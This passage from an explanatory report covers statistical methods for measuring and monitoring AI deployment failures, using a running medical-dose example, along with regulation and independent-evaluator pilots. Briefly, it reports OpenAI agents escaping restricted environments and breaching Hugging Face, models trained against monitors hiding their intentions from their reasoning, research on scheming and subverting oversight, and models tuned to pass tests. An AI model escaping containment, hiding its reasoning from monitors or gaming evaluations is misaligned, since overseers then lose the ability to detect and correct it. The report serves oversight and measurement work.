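The combined rate rises because more of the use now takes place in the worse channel. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses in the combined data. *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) retells a well-known case. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the individual departments showed no such pattern. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

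Standardisation removes the effect by using the same mix for both periods. With the old mix, the new rates give (50/80) × 1.8 + (30/80) × 4.5, or 2.8 per 10,000. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) shows that Simpson's paradox cannot occur when both totals use the same weights. If every rate falls and the weights stay fixed, the average must also fall.

The 3.5 is how often people now encounter an unsafe dose, which amounts to 27,900 failures a month, up from 25,000. The 2.8 is better evidence of whether the assistant has become safer for the same kind of use. A company deciding whether to buy the assistant should ask for the 4.5, or preferably for the rate among customers like itself. If the developer caused the shift, perhaps by marketing the assistant to pharmacies, the extra failures are partly a result of its decision, and it can't use the 2.8 to excuse them.

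Standardisation can greatly change a safety claim. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, applied it to Tesla's reports. In the original figures, cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile than cars using only active safety features such as automatic braking. But about 93% of Autopilot miles were on freeways, compared with 30% of the other miles, and a study of ordinary drivers had found about twice as many crashes per mile on other roads. When Goodall gave both groups the same mix of roads, Autopilot's average advantage fell to 10%, and in 2 of the 11 quarters cars on Autopilot crashed more often than the others. This result relies on the ratio from ordinary drivers, because nobody outside Tesla knew how much more often cars on Autopilot crashed away from freeways.

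When the channels' rates move in opposite directions, the choice of mix can also determine whether the standardised rate rises or falls. If the app's rate fell from 2 to 1 and the customers' rate rose from 5 to 6, the standardised rate would fall from 3.1 to 2.9 with the old mix and rise from 3.9 to 4.1 with the new one. The developer should therefore choose the standard mix before it sees the results, and publish the separate rates as well.

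### Small contexts and severe failures

Suppose one of the customers with retained records is a clinic with 10,000 conversations a month, and the assistant gives an unsafe dose in 5% of them. Those 500 failures add only 0.06 to the combined rate of 3.1 failures per 10,000 conversations. If the clinic's rate doubled to 10%, the combined rate would rise by only another 0.06.

A larger customer could also affect the combined rate. If a pharmacy chain has 300,000 conversations a month and 2% of them fail, it accounts for 0.4% of measured use and 24% of measured failures. Eliminating those failures would lower the combined rate from 3.1 to about 2.4, a bigger improvement than cutting every channel's failure rate by a tenth.

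*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models to be fairer in one respect makes them less fair in others, and found a case where an average hid harm. The results showed no such side effect when all contexts were analysed together, but splitting them by context showed that the models did significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability in ambiguous situations.

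Weighting failures by severity can change which channel looks worse. Suppose 200 of the app's 10,000 failures are severe, and 100 of the second channel's 15,000 are. The second channel does more total harm if one severe failure counts as much as 10 mild ones, but the app does more if it counts as much as 100. The ranking changes at a weight of about 51. Because the choice of weight is a judgment, it helps to publish the mild and severe counts along with the weight at which the ranking changes.

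The result of standardisation also depends on how severe a crash must be to count. In the driving study that Goodall used, crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police were twice as common per mile off freeways as on them. Crashes that set off an airbag were slightly more common on freeways, at 29 per 100 million miles compared with 26. Standardising with the airbag rates would not have reduced Autopilot's 43% advantage, but those rates come from only about nine crashes, too few to support either conclusion.

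### Estimating contexts with little data

When the developer samples 50 conversations from each of 2,000 customers, most samples will contain no failures. A customer with one failure has a measured rate of 200 per 10,000, which is forty times the channel's average. Accepting that rate would overreact to a single conversation, but assigning the customer the channel's average would ignore the failure.

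Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It uses a hierarchical model, which assumes that each customer has its own failure rate and that these rates scatter around a common average. A guide by Stan, a statistics program, shows how to estimate the amount of scatter from the data. In its simplest form, the estimate for one customer is

Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × average rate, with Z = n / (n + K).

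Here n is the number of conversations sampled from the customer, and K is the variation within customers divided by the variation between them. A customer's own record counts more when the developer has read more of that customer's conversations and when customers differ more from one another.

K equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the within-customer correlation from the sampling section. With ρ = 0.05, K is 19 and Z is 0.72, so the estimate for the customer with one failure is about 146 per 10,000. If customers were much more alike, with ρ = 0.001, Z would be about 0.05 and the estimate would be about 14 per 10,000. So the same failure could justify an urgent call to the customer or only a larger sample, depending on how much customers differ in general.

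Insurers have long used this formula. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) extends it to Waymo's driverless cars, using data on 648 crashes over about 116 million miles in four US metropolitan areas. Z ranged from 0.12 to 0.46 across the cities, so the shared average had more weight in every estimate than the city's own record. Partial pooling clearly outperformed treating the cities separately.

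*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also finds that partial pooling gives steadier estimates than full pooling or no pooling when groups have samples of different sizes. The UK AI Security Institute has built software for partial pooling, and *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gives reliable results even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. This is more useful for common failures than for unsafe doses, because 20 conversations will nearly always contain no unsafe doses and the estimate will depend mostly on other customers' data.

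The method makes estimates more precise but adds some bias, as *Aspirin* explains in a worked example that combines six medical trials. That bias can be dangerous in a safety assessment because pooling pulls the estimate for a truly bad customer towards the average, most strongly where the developer has read least. A cautious developer would use pooled rates for its estimates but still investigate a customer whose raw count looks alarming.

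Pooling also cannot fill in the unmeasured 20 million. A deployment with no data has a Z of 0, so the formula would give it the average of the measured deployments, which again assumes that data are missing at random. Jang warns that a new city is not a random draw from the same risks as the existing ones. The same is true of downloaded copies, which differ from the app in who runs them and with what safeguards. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) combines several of these ideas by pooling related kinds of task, weighting them by expected use, and expressing the remaining uncertainty as a range of probabilities.

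### Failures that strike everywhere at once

Jang's model includes an effect for each software version that applies in every city, because an update can change the risk everywhere on the same day. An update to the assistant can likewise change the risk in all its deployments at once, and an average across deployments can't show this.

Suppose each of 2,000 customers has a 1% chance of a serious fault in a given month. If the faults occur independently, about 20 customers will have one in a typical month, and almost never more than 35. If the only possible cause is a flaw in the shared model, there will be no faults in 99 months out of 100, and in the other month all 2,000 customers will have one. The average is 20 a month either way, but a support team sized for 20 faults couldn't handle 2,000 at once. Customers also couldn't switch to each other's products, because those would have the same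 fault.

Researchers call reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that it can do harm even without a sudden shock. When many employers screen applicants with the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives for any one employer. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), other work on matching applicants to places found that a shared algorithm made outcomes more variable, particularly for high-risk people.

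A shared model can also fail the same people repeatedly. If a patient's unusual condition leads the assistant to suggest an unsafe dose, a pharmacy's checking software built on the same model may approve it for the same reason. It is unclear how much overlap to expect. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made different systems fail the same individuals. For systems that each adapted the same general model (a foundation model) to their own task, the results were mixed and depended on how the model was adapted.

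The developer can measure how much the products' failures overlap by sending the same questions through several of them. In the earlier comparison of 1,000 dose questions, the app failed on 20 and the host on 40. If their failures were unrelated, both would fail on about one question (1,000 × 2% × 4% = 0.8), but both failed on 15. Some of those questions may be hard for any model, which the developer could check by trying them on a competitor's model.

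With an overlap that large, a fault found in the app is good evidence of the same fault in deployments the developer can't see. Fixing it won't help all of them, though, because a new version doesn't replace copies already downloaded.

### One number or a table

There are good reasons to publish a single headline number. Boards and the public will remember at most one figure, and if the developer doesn't supply it, someone else will choose one. A fixed formula also makes selective reporting harder, as it does for a composite score.

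However, a single figure can make a close decision look settled. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 82% when the safety threshold is 80%. Without a margin of error, we can't tell whether it has passed. Similarly, if the developer's limit were 4 unsafe doses per 10,000 conversations, the combined estimate of 3.1 would seem to meet it. But sampling error alone means the rate could be as high as 4.4, and the unmeasured use could bring the total to 12.5.

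A table is the better main result, with the overall range as its last line. For the assistant it might look like this, before allowing for sampling error:

| Context | Conversations a month | Failures per 10,000 | Failures a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 50 million | 2.0 | 10,000 | Random sample |
| Customers with retained records | 30 million | 5.0 | 15,000 | Sample of customers |
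| – pharmacy chain | 300,000 | 200 | 6,000 | Separate sample |
| – clinic | 10,000 | 500 | 500 | Separate sample |
| Customers that keep their own records | 15 million | 0 to 50 | 0 to 75,000 | Assumed cap |
| Copies run by others | 5 million (estimate) | 0 to 50 | 0 to 25,000 | Assumed cap, uncertain use |
| All | 100 million | 2.5 to 12.5 | 25,000 to 125,000 | Combined |

The second row already includes the pharmacy chain and the clinic, so the total doesn't count them again. The pharmacy chain belongs in the table because it produces so many failures, and the clinic because its users face the highest risk.

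The developer has to choose these worst contexts carefully, because some customers will show high failure rates by chance. If all 2,000 customers had the same true rate of 5 per 10,000, samples of 50 conversations from each would contain about 50 failures altogether. Nearly 50 customers would then appear to fail at 200 per 10,000 or more. A fresh sample from each of those customers would show which of them, if any, belong in the table.

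## Following the indicators over time and deciding when to act

That table describes one month. Next month's table will show a real change only if the developer measures the same things in the same way, so it should choose a small set of core indicators and keep them the same. For the assistant, these might be unsafe doses in each measured channel, severe unsafe doses, refusals of safe dose questions, and coverage. The developer should record each indicator's definition, denominator, sampling method and grader, including the grader's exact instructions. If a definition turns out to be bad, the developer can publish results under both the old definition and a better one for a few months before dropping the old one.

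Graders need replacing more often than definitions, because companies retire old models. The grader described earlier flags 11.8 per 10,000 app conversations. A new one with the same sensitivity and half the false positive rate would flag 6.8, a 42% drop even if the assistant hadn't changed. To avoid mistaking such a drop for an improvement in the assistant, the developer can run both graders on the same conversations for several weeks and have experts read every conversation that either one flags. It can also have the current grader label a fixed set of expert-labelled conversations every month. Because the conversations stay the same, any change in the grader's labels must come from a change in the grader.

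A fixed core can't detect a failure that nobody has defined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks that, in limited internal use, failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on those failures. To find such failures, the developer in the example could have people read 500 random conversations a month without a checklist. By the rule of three, that would reliably reveal only failures that occur in more than about 0.6% of conversations, so the developer should also read complaints and incident reports.

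### Why weekly checks produce false alarms

Suppose the developer labels 50,000 random app conversations every week, without errors, and calculates a 95% confidence interval each time. It raises an alarm whenever the interval excludes the usual rate of 2 per 10,000. If nothing changes, each week still has about a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in t weeks is

1 − 0.95^t,

which is 40% after 10 weeks and 93% after a year. A developer that tracked 20 indicators this way would get about one false alarm a week.

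Setting the limit above the usual rate reduces false alarms. If the developer raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies above 3 per 10,000, an alarm requires 23 failures in one week. At a true rate of 2 per 10,000, the chance of an alarm in a year is below 2%. The method is least reliable when the true rate is close to the limit. At a rate of exactly 3, which the developer has decided to tolerate, the chance of an alarm in a year is about 80%.

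GLIDE's *Monitoring a deployed system for drift*, a tutorial for a Python library, simulates such a case. For 50 weeks, an assistant invents facts in 28% of conversations, below the limit of 30%. Each week a model grades 100 conversations and people review 20 of them. Ordinary weekly intervals raised four false alarms, while the library's monitor raised none.

### A test that stays valid every week

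The alternative is easiest to understand as a bet. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the app's failure rate is above the limit of 3 per 10,000. Each week the developer counts the failures, k, in its 50,000 conversations and multiplies the gambler's money by

(4/3)^k × e^(−5).

The multiplier is the probability of k failures if the rate were 4 per 10,000 (20 expected), divided by the probability if it were 3 (15 expected). If the true rate is 3, the multiplier averages 1, so the gambler can't expect a profit. If the rate is lower, the gambler can expect to lose.

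If the game's average multiplier is at most 1, the gambler's chance of ever turning 1 unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. It lets the developer check every week and raise an alarm when the money reaches 20 units, with a total chance of a false alarm of at most 5%.

| Week | Failures in the sample | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
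| 1 | 12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 22 | 3.78 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 19 | 1.59 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 24 | 6.72 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 21 | 2.83 | 24 |

The alarm comes in week 5, after 98 failures in 250,000 conversations, or 3.9 per 10,000. If the true rate is already 4 per 10,000 when the test begins, the test takes about five weeks on average to raise an alarm. Ordinary weekly intervals would take three or four, so the protection against false alarms delays detection by only about one or two weeks.

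The same bets also give a confidence sequence, a series of intervals with a 95% chance that all of them are correct. The developer bets against every possible limit, not just 3, and rules out any limit against which the money has reached 20. After week 5, it can rule out an average rate to date of less than 3.02 per 10,000. An ordinary interval, calculated once from the same data, would start at about 3.2.

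GLIDE's *Monitors* describes a version for which the developer doesn't have to guess the size of the rise. It raises an alarm when

R − u(V)/t > τ,

where R is the average of the t weekly rates so far, τ is the limit, and V adds up the squared differences between each week's rate and the average of the weeks before it. The margin u(V) comes from averaging over bets of every size β between 0 and 1. It is the solution of

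∫ exp(βu − ψ(β)V) dβ = 1/δ, with ψ(β) = −ln(1 − β) − β,

where δ is the tolerated chance of a false alarm. The weekly rates can combine a few human labels with many model labels, as in PPI++, but the developer must set the weight on the grader from earlier weeks' data.

This version suits common failures. With δ at 5%, u is at least 4.5, so if unsafe doses rose from 2 to 4 per 10,000, an alarm against a limit of 3 would take about 45,000 weeks. For rare failures, the developer should bet on counts, as in the table.

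Both versions react slowly after a long quiet period. In a second GLIDE simulation, the rate of invented facts started to climb after week 15 and eventually reached 63%. The monitor raised its alarm in week 38, when the true rate was about 55%. It was set to allow a 30% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter setting would have taken longer. In the betting version, ten normal weeks with 10 failures each would reduce the gambler's money to less than a billionth of a unit. If the rate then doubled to 4 per 10,000, the alarm would take about 33 more weeks to sound.

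GLIDE suggests averaging only over recent weeks. Another remedy is to start a new bet every month and give each a twelfth of the year's 5% allowance, so the money must reach 240 instead of 20. A doubling would then trigger an alarm eight or nine weeks after the next bet began, or in two or three weeks if the developer labelled 200,000 conversations a week. The ordinary weekly interval is still useful as a cue to label more conversations, as long as nobody withdraws a product because of it alone.

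### Finding out what changed

An alarm may be due to a change in the model, in what users ask, in a deployer's settings, or in the measurement. The developer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time. In the app, unsafe doses occur only in the 1% of conversations about doses, so the developer can replay just those. The results in the table are invented and converted to rates for the whole app.

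| What the developer measures | Failures per 10,000 | Change due to |
|---|---|---|
| Old conversations with their original labels | 2.0 | |
| The same conversations, labelled by the current grader | 2.2 | Measurement (× 1.1) |
| Old questions, current model, old settings | 2.2 | Model (no change) |
| Old questions, current model and settings | 3.3 | Settings (× 1.5) |
| Current conversations | 3.9 | Users (× 1.2) |

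The main cause here is a setting, perhaps an instruction to give shorter answers that leads the assistant to drop its warnings, so retraining the model would be the wrong response. The last row also includes anything the replay did not reproduce, so the developer should check whether people ask more dose questions than before. Each replay needs about 2,000 dose questions to distinguish 2.2 from 3.3 reliably. A small unexplained remainder is normal because rates can drift even within one deployment.

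The developer's records may include changes to the instructions for a customer's product, but not changes to the customer's filters. The developer can compare customers that changed a setting with similar customers that didn't, or ask customers what they changed.

### Limits and responses

For each core indicator, the developer should write down the limit, the test, the response and who has the authority to order it before seeing the results. A developer that chooses the limit afterward will usually find a reason to tolerate the results. For the app, an alarm at 3 unsafe doses per 10,000 might require an investigation within a week, and an alarm at 5 might require a return to the previous version. A fall in coverage below 75% could also require an investigation, since a rate can improve because the customers with the worst results have left the sampling frame.

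Some failures call for action after a single case. OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in a simulation of that incident, the new system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach. When another model reached the internet in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes a central switch that stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI can also take down the models it runs on its own servers for outside users, but no such switch works on a downloaded copy.

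| Response | Own app | Customers' products | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everyone | Customers that accept updates; the rest when the old version closes | Only people who download it |
| Changed default, such as a stricter filter | Everyone | Most customers, unless they can turn it off | Nobody |
| Notice to deployers | Not needed | Every customer, though some won't act | Known hosts and readers of a public warning |
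| Closed account | One user | One customer and all its users | Nobody |

Suppose a new version halves the rate of unsafe doses wherever it runs. The app's failures fall from 10,000 to 5,000 a month. In the second channel, 3 million of the 30 million conversations still use an old version, so the channel's failures fall from 15,000 to 8,250 if those customers have a typical failure rate. The developer can put a filter in front of the old version and announce a closing date, but closing it abruptly could break a product that a clinic depends on.

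The downloaded copies keep their original failure rate, with up to 25,000 failures a month under the earlier cap. The developer can release corrected parameters, ask the largest hosts to switch, and repeat the paired test on those hosts to check whether they have switched. Closing accounts can add to the problem, because a banned user may move to a downloaded copy.

### When an indicator becomes a target

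People can improve an indicator without making the system safer. A product team judged on failures per conversation could lower the rate by splitting long conversations in two, or by having the assistant refuse every question about doses. The core set of indicators should therefore include refusals of safe questions.

Choosing between versions has a similar effect, even when everyone is honest. If ten versions all fail on 2% of dose questions and the developer tests each on 1,000 questions, the best of the ten will fail on only about 1.3% of them by luck. Training on the test questions makes the problem worse, since a model can learn the answers to those questions and little else.

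OpenAI's 2025 results for its GPT-5 update partly fit this pattern. Improvements on psychosis and emotional reliance were larger on its hard tests than in real traffic, but the improvement on self-harm was not. Tuning to the tests could explain these gaps, but so could differences between the test prompts and ordinary conversations. In the 2026 *AIR-BENCH Live* tests, filters produced perfect scores, which is clearer evidence that a score can improve while the model stays the same.

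Indicators that rely on a model's written reasoning are especially fragile, because training a model to avoid a monitor's flags could teach it to leave its intentions out of that reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now evaluates "monitorability", meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before release. A fall in flags is much stronger evidence of improved safety if monitorability hasn't also fallen.

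Indicators hidden from the staff who train the model can reveal when a score has stopped measuring safety. The developer could split 2,000 dose questions at random, give one half to those staff, and have a separate team use the other half only at release. If the failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5% on the half the staff can see but only to 1.6% on the hidden half, most of the improvement is specific to the questions they saw. A gap that large between the halves would arise by chance about one time in 40.

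The hidden half of the questions also becomes less reliable over time, because rejecting a version for its results on them reveals some information about them. The developer should regularly replace some of these questions with ones from recent traffic. A random sample of real conversations is harder to train for because it changes every week, but a model can still be trained to satisfy the grader, which stays the same. A second grader that plays no part in training is a useful check for this.

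### Legal duties in December 2026

Current law mostly requires monitoring plans and incident reports rather than failure rates. Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, which comes closest to the methods described here, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance "throughout their lifetime", from deployers or other sources (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*). Under the Act, the provider is whoever puts the system on the market under their own name. For a hospital triage tool built on the assistant, that would probably be the customer rather than the model's developer.

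It is unclear when this duty starts. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The postponement covers three sections of Chapter III. Article 72 is in a different chapter, for which the general starting date was 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly treats monitoring and incident reporting as already in force for many regulated products. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, however, gives the two later dates for incident reporting.

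The later dates seem more workable, because the postponed rules include those that determine which systems are high-risk. On a literal reading, though, the duty already applies, so a cautious provider would start monitoring now. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

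Several other duties affect who learns about a failure:

- Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and tell the provider about serious incidents (Article 26). This is among the postponed rules.
- A company that supplies a model for someone else's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access the provider will get (Article 25, also postponed).
- Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones, must track serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (Article 55). This has applied since August 2025.
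- In California, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

The 2026 regulation also divides supervision between the AI Office and national authorities. When one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office usually supervises the system, receives its incident reports and can order the company to keep relevant data. National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on the same model. Reports of the same fault could therefore go to several authorities, with none receiving them all.

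None of these rules would require the developer to publish its rate of 2 unsafe doses per 10,000 app conversations, although a death caused by one of them might be a reportable incident in the EU. Even where the law does require monitoring, it does not specify how to do it. *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* (Gauci, 2026) notes that the NIST report found no standard way to detect drift in systems whose output is partly random.

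### OpenAI's "most"

Some developers monitor more than the law requires. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that it now monitors its frontier models across "most internal and external deployment settings", including every internal deployment that uses tools. Three weeks earlier, The Tribune had reported that the monitoring covered all internal use of Codex but only selected external deployments, so external monitoring seems to have grown quickly.

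"Most" could refer to products, customers or conversations. A company could monitor nine of its ten products and still miss most use of its system if that use was in the tenth. It could also monitor a deployment without knowing its failure rate, since a monitor built to catch agents escaping from a sandbox may not check for unsafe doses.

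## Checking an aggregate safety claim made by someone else

When a developer uses a word like "most" in an announcement, or says a new model is safer than the last one, readers usually have no records to check the claim against. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that "safer" only means the new model scored better on tests someone built, and that the claim is no sounder than those tests. Readers can still learn a lot by working out what a claim leaves out.

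Suppose the developer in the example announced, "Our assistant gives unsafe medical advice in only 0.03% of conversations." This is the combined rate of 3.1 per 10,000, rounded. The claim leaves the questions below unanswered.

1. Which failure? The developer counted unsafe doses. Other bad medical advice, such as telling someone to ignore chest pain, isn't in the figure.
2. Which unit? Conversations, including those about cooking and programming. In the app, the assistant gets 2% of dose questions wrong.
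3. Which contexts? The app and the customers with retained records, whose rates are 2 and 5 per 10,000.
4. What coverage? 80% of estimated use, if the developer's list of deployments is complete.
5. How did the developer choose the conversations? At random. A figure based on complaints or on test prompts would mean something else.
6. Who or what labelled them, and how often were the labels wrong? Without any correction, the grader described earlier would have put the app's rate at 11.8 per 10,000 instead of 2.0.
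7. What is the interval? From 1.9 to 4.4 per 10,000, allowing only for sampling error.
8. What did the developer leave out? The number of severe failures, and the other 20 million conversations, which could bring the total to 12.5 per 10,000.
9. Who could have contradicted the developer? Nobody, unless someone outside the company had access to the records and the right to publish.

Readers can start with how the claim defines a failure, because a narrow interval is of little use when the definition is vague. If the claim leaves out a detail, its figure may still be right, but readers should take the claim in its narrowest sense. For example, a claim that doesn't specify its contexts probably covers only the developer's own app.

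### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's estimates of 27 October 2025, used earlier as an example of rates per user and per message, are a good test for these questions. OpenAI gave shares of weekly users but no total. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* multiplied the first two shares by a figure of 800 million weekly users to get numbers of people, and the same calculation gives the number for the third.

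| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent (explicit signs) | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The rows add up to about 3 million people, but OpenAI notes that some users show more than one kind of sign. The number of different people could be between 1.2 million and 3 million.

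The definitions are easily lost when others report the figures. OpenAI counted people whose messages showed possible signs of a problem, which is much weaker than a diagnosis. City AM's *ChatGPT* described the people in the second row as users who exhibit "routine suicidal thoughts", though OpenAI had counted anyone who had such a conversation in a single week.

The weekly figure also can't simply be converted to a yearly one. The yearly number would be 560,000 if the same people showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, and 29 million if they were different people each week.

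OpenAI says the figures describe ChatGPT, but it doesn't say which week, countries or types of account they cover. Other companies' products built on the same models could have much higher or lower shares, especially if they offer companionship or therapy.

OpenAI gives neither a sample size nor a confidence interval. If it had examined 100,000 users and found signs of psychosis or mania in 70, the 95% confidence interval for all its users would run from about 440,000 to 710,000 people.

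Labelling errors could matter far more than that. OpenAI acknowledges that its system raises some false alarms, which can outnumber real cases when a problem is this rare. But it doesn't say whether it removed them from the published shares. If nine in ten of the 560,000 were false alarms, and the system caught 80% of real cases, the true number would be 70,000. If none were false alarms and the system caught only half of real cases, the true number would be 1.1 million.

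Even 70,000 people a week would be a good reason to work on the problem. The estimates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since people who are already ill also use it. They can't show a trend either, because they cover one period, and OpenAI warned that they might "change materially" as its methods improved.

OpenAI's most important omission is how often ChatGPT responded badly to these users. It reported that bad responses in real traffic had fallen by 65% to 80%, but not the rates before or after. A fall from 20% to 7% and a fall from 2% to 0.7% are both 65% reductions, but the first leaves ten times as many bad responses.

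OpenAI asked clinicians to compare the new model's answers with GPT-4o's, using 1,814 responses across the three areas. The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model. Most of the automated tests showed larger reductions, but they compared the new model with an earlier GPT-5, so the two sets of figures don't contradict each other. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of the ratings. Because they were rating ChatGPT's answers, their agreement doesn't show how accurately OpenAI identified users in distress.

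City AM called the update "an illusion of care" in its headline and argued that vulnerable people remained at risk because so many people use ChatGPT. The point about scale is fair, but without the failure rate, nobody outside OpenAI can say how large the remaining risk is.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a follow-up from May, contains test results but no new estimates of how many users are affected. It describes short notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to later ones, which could help with risks that build up slowly. In long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, "safe-response performance" improved by 50%. The paper again gives no starting point, so the share of safe answers could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

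### Outside researchers' questions in Anthropic's pilot

Only OpenAI had the records that could have contradicted its estimates. In a pilot published in August 2026, Anthropic tried to address this problem by having teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR write their own questions about people's use of Claude. Anthropic Insights, the privacy-preserving tool described earlier, answered the questions for each conversation, and the teams received only totals and descriptions of groups. Anthropic (2026) believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's usage data. It also admits that the analyses AI companies publish often answer questions the companies chose themselves.

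The contracts gave the researchers a good deal of freedom. Anthropic says it could review their work only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. It asked for some corrections to how the teams described the tool, but had no control over their conclusions. However, Anthropic chose three groups it already knew and trusted, paid for the analysis, and kept the final decision on what data to share.

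The Stanford and Oxford teams each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 Claude Code conversations, all from April and May 2026. The pilot included only users on the Free, Pro or Max plans and excluded Team and Enterprise accounts and API customers, so in the running example it would cover part of the app and none of the other 50 million conversations.

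The findings so far are mostly about how people work with Claude:

- The Stanford team found that people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in more than half of conversations. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. In nearly three quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted.
- The Oxford team found that Claude's refusals and disagreements tended to occur in the same conversations as users pushing back, and its warmth in the same conversations as users being more positive. This doesn't show which caused which.
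- METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. They rely on Claude's guesses of how long a task would take without AI, though METR found that such guesses correlated with developers' real times in an earlier study.

The Stanford result is relevant to safety because it suggests that a wrong answer could often matter, though none of these results is a failure rate. Anthropic published its account before the Oxford and METR teams had finished their papers.

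Anthropic redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of each team's group descriptions, which covered 3% to 4.3% of the conversations. It says it shared most descriptions of misuse and held back those that explained how users got around its safeguards. It told the teams why it had removed each group. These omissions wouldn't much affect a finding that applies to half of all conversations, but a failure that occurs in 2 of every 10,000 could fall entirely within the missing 4%.

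Anthropic also released the exact results the teams received, so other researchers can check the teams' interpretations, but they can't ask new questions or read the conversations behind a total. Testers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data and failed, although they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which would protect privacy better but hide more rare failures.

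A pilot like this could measure unsafe doses only poorly. About 50 of 250,000 app conversations should contain one. The grader described earlier would flag 45 of these and about 250 harmless conversations, and a team that saw only the total of about 295 couldn't tell how many contained unsafe doses. The work was also too slow for most decisions about releasing a model. It began in February, and the teams had about 60 days to analyse their results.

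### Evaluators inside the companies

Another approach is to let outsiders work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-level access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Newer evaluators get less access and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

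OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. Three of them will mainly examine its models and safeguards:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the questions they will examine, including whether training encourages models to subvert oversight and whether their reasoning would reveal it.
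- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Within that run it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception.

The fourth, Goodfire, analyses the inner workings of models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than an outside check.

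Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually clearly. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot and says its access is not "employee-like".

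| | Anthropic's pilot | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the questions | The researchers, with technical and legal review | METR, according to Anthropic | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| What the outsiders see | Totals and group descriptions | Internal systems, without customer data | Selected models, tests and training records |
| What the company can remove | Private or confidential details, and ways around safeguards | Narrowly defined confidential information | Confidential information; for Transluce, also results on internal-only models |
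| Customers' deployments | Not included | Customer data excluded | Not in the first phase, which covers training and internal use |

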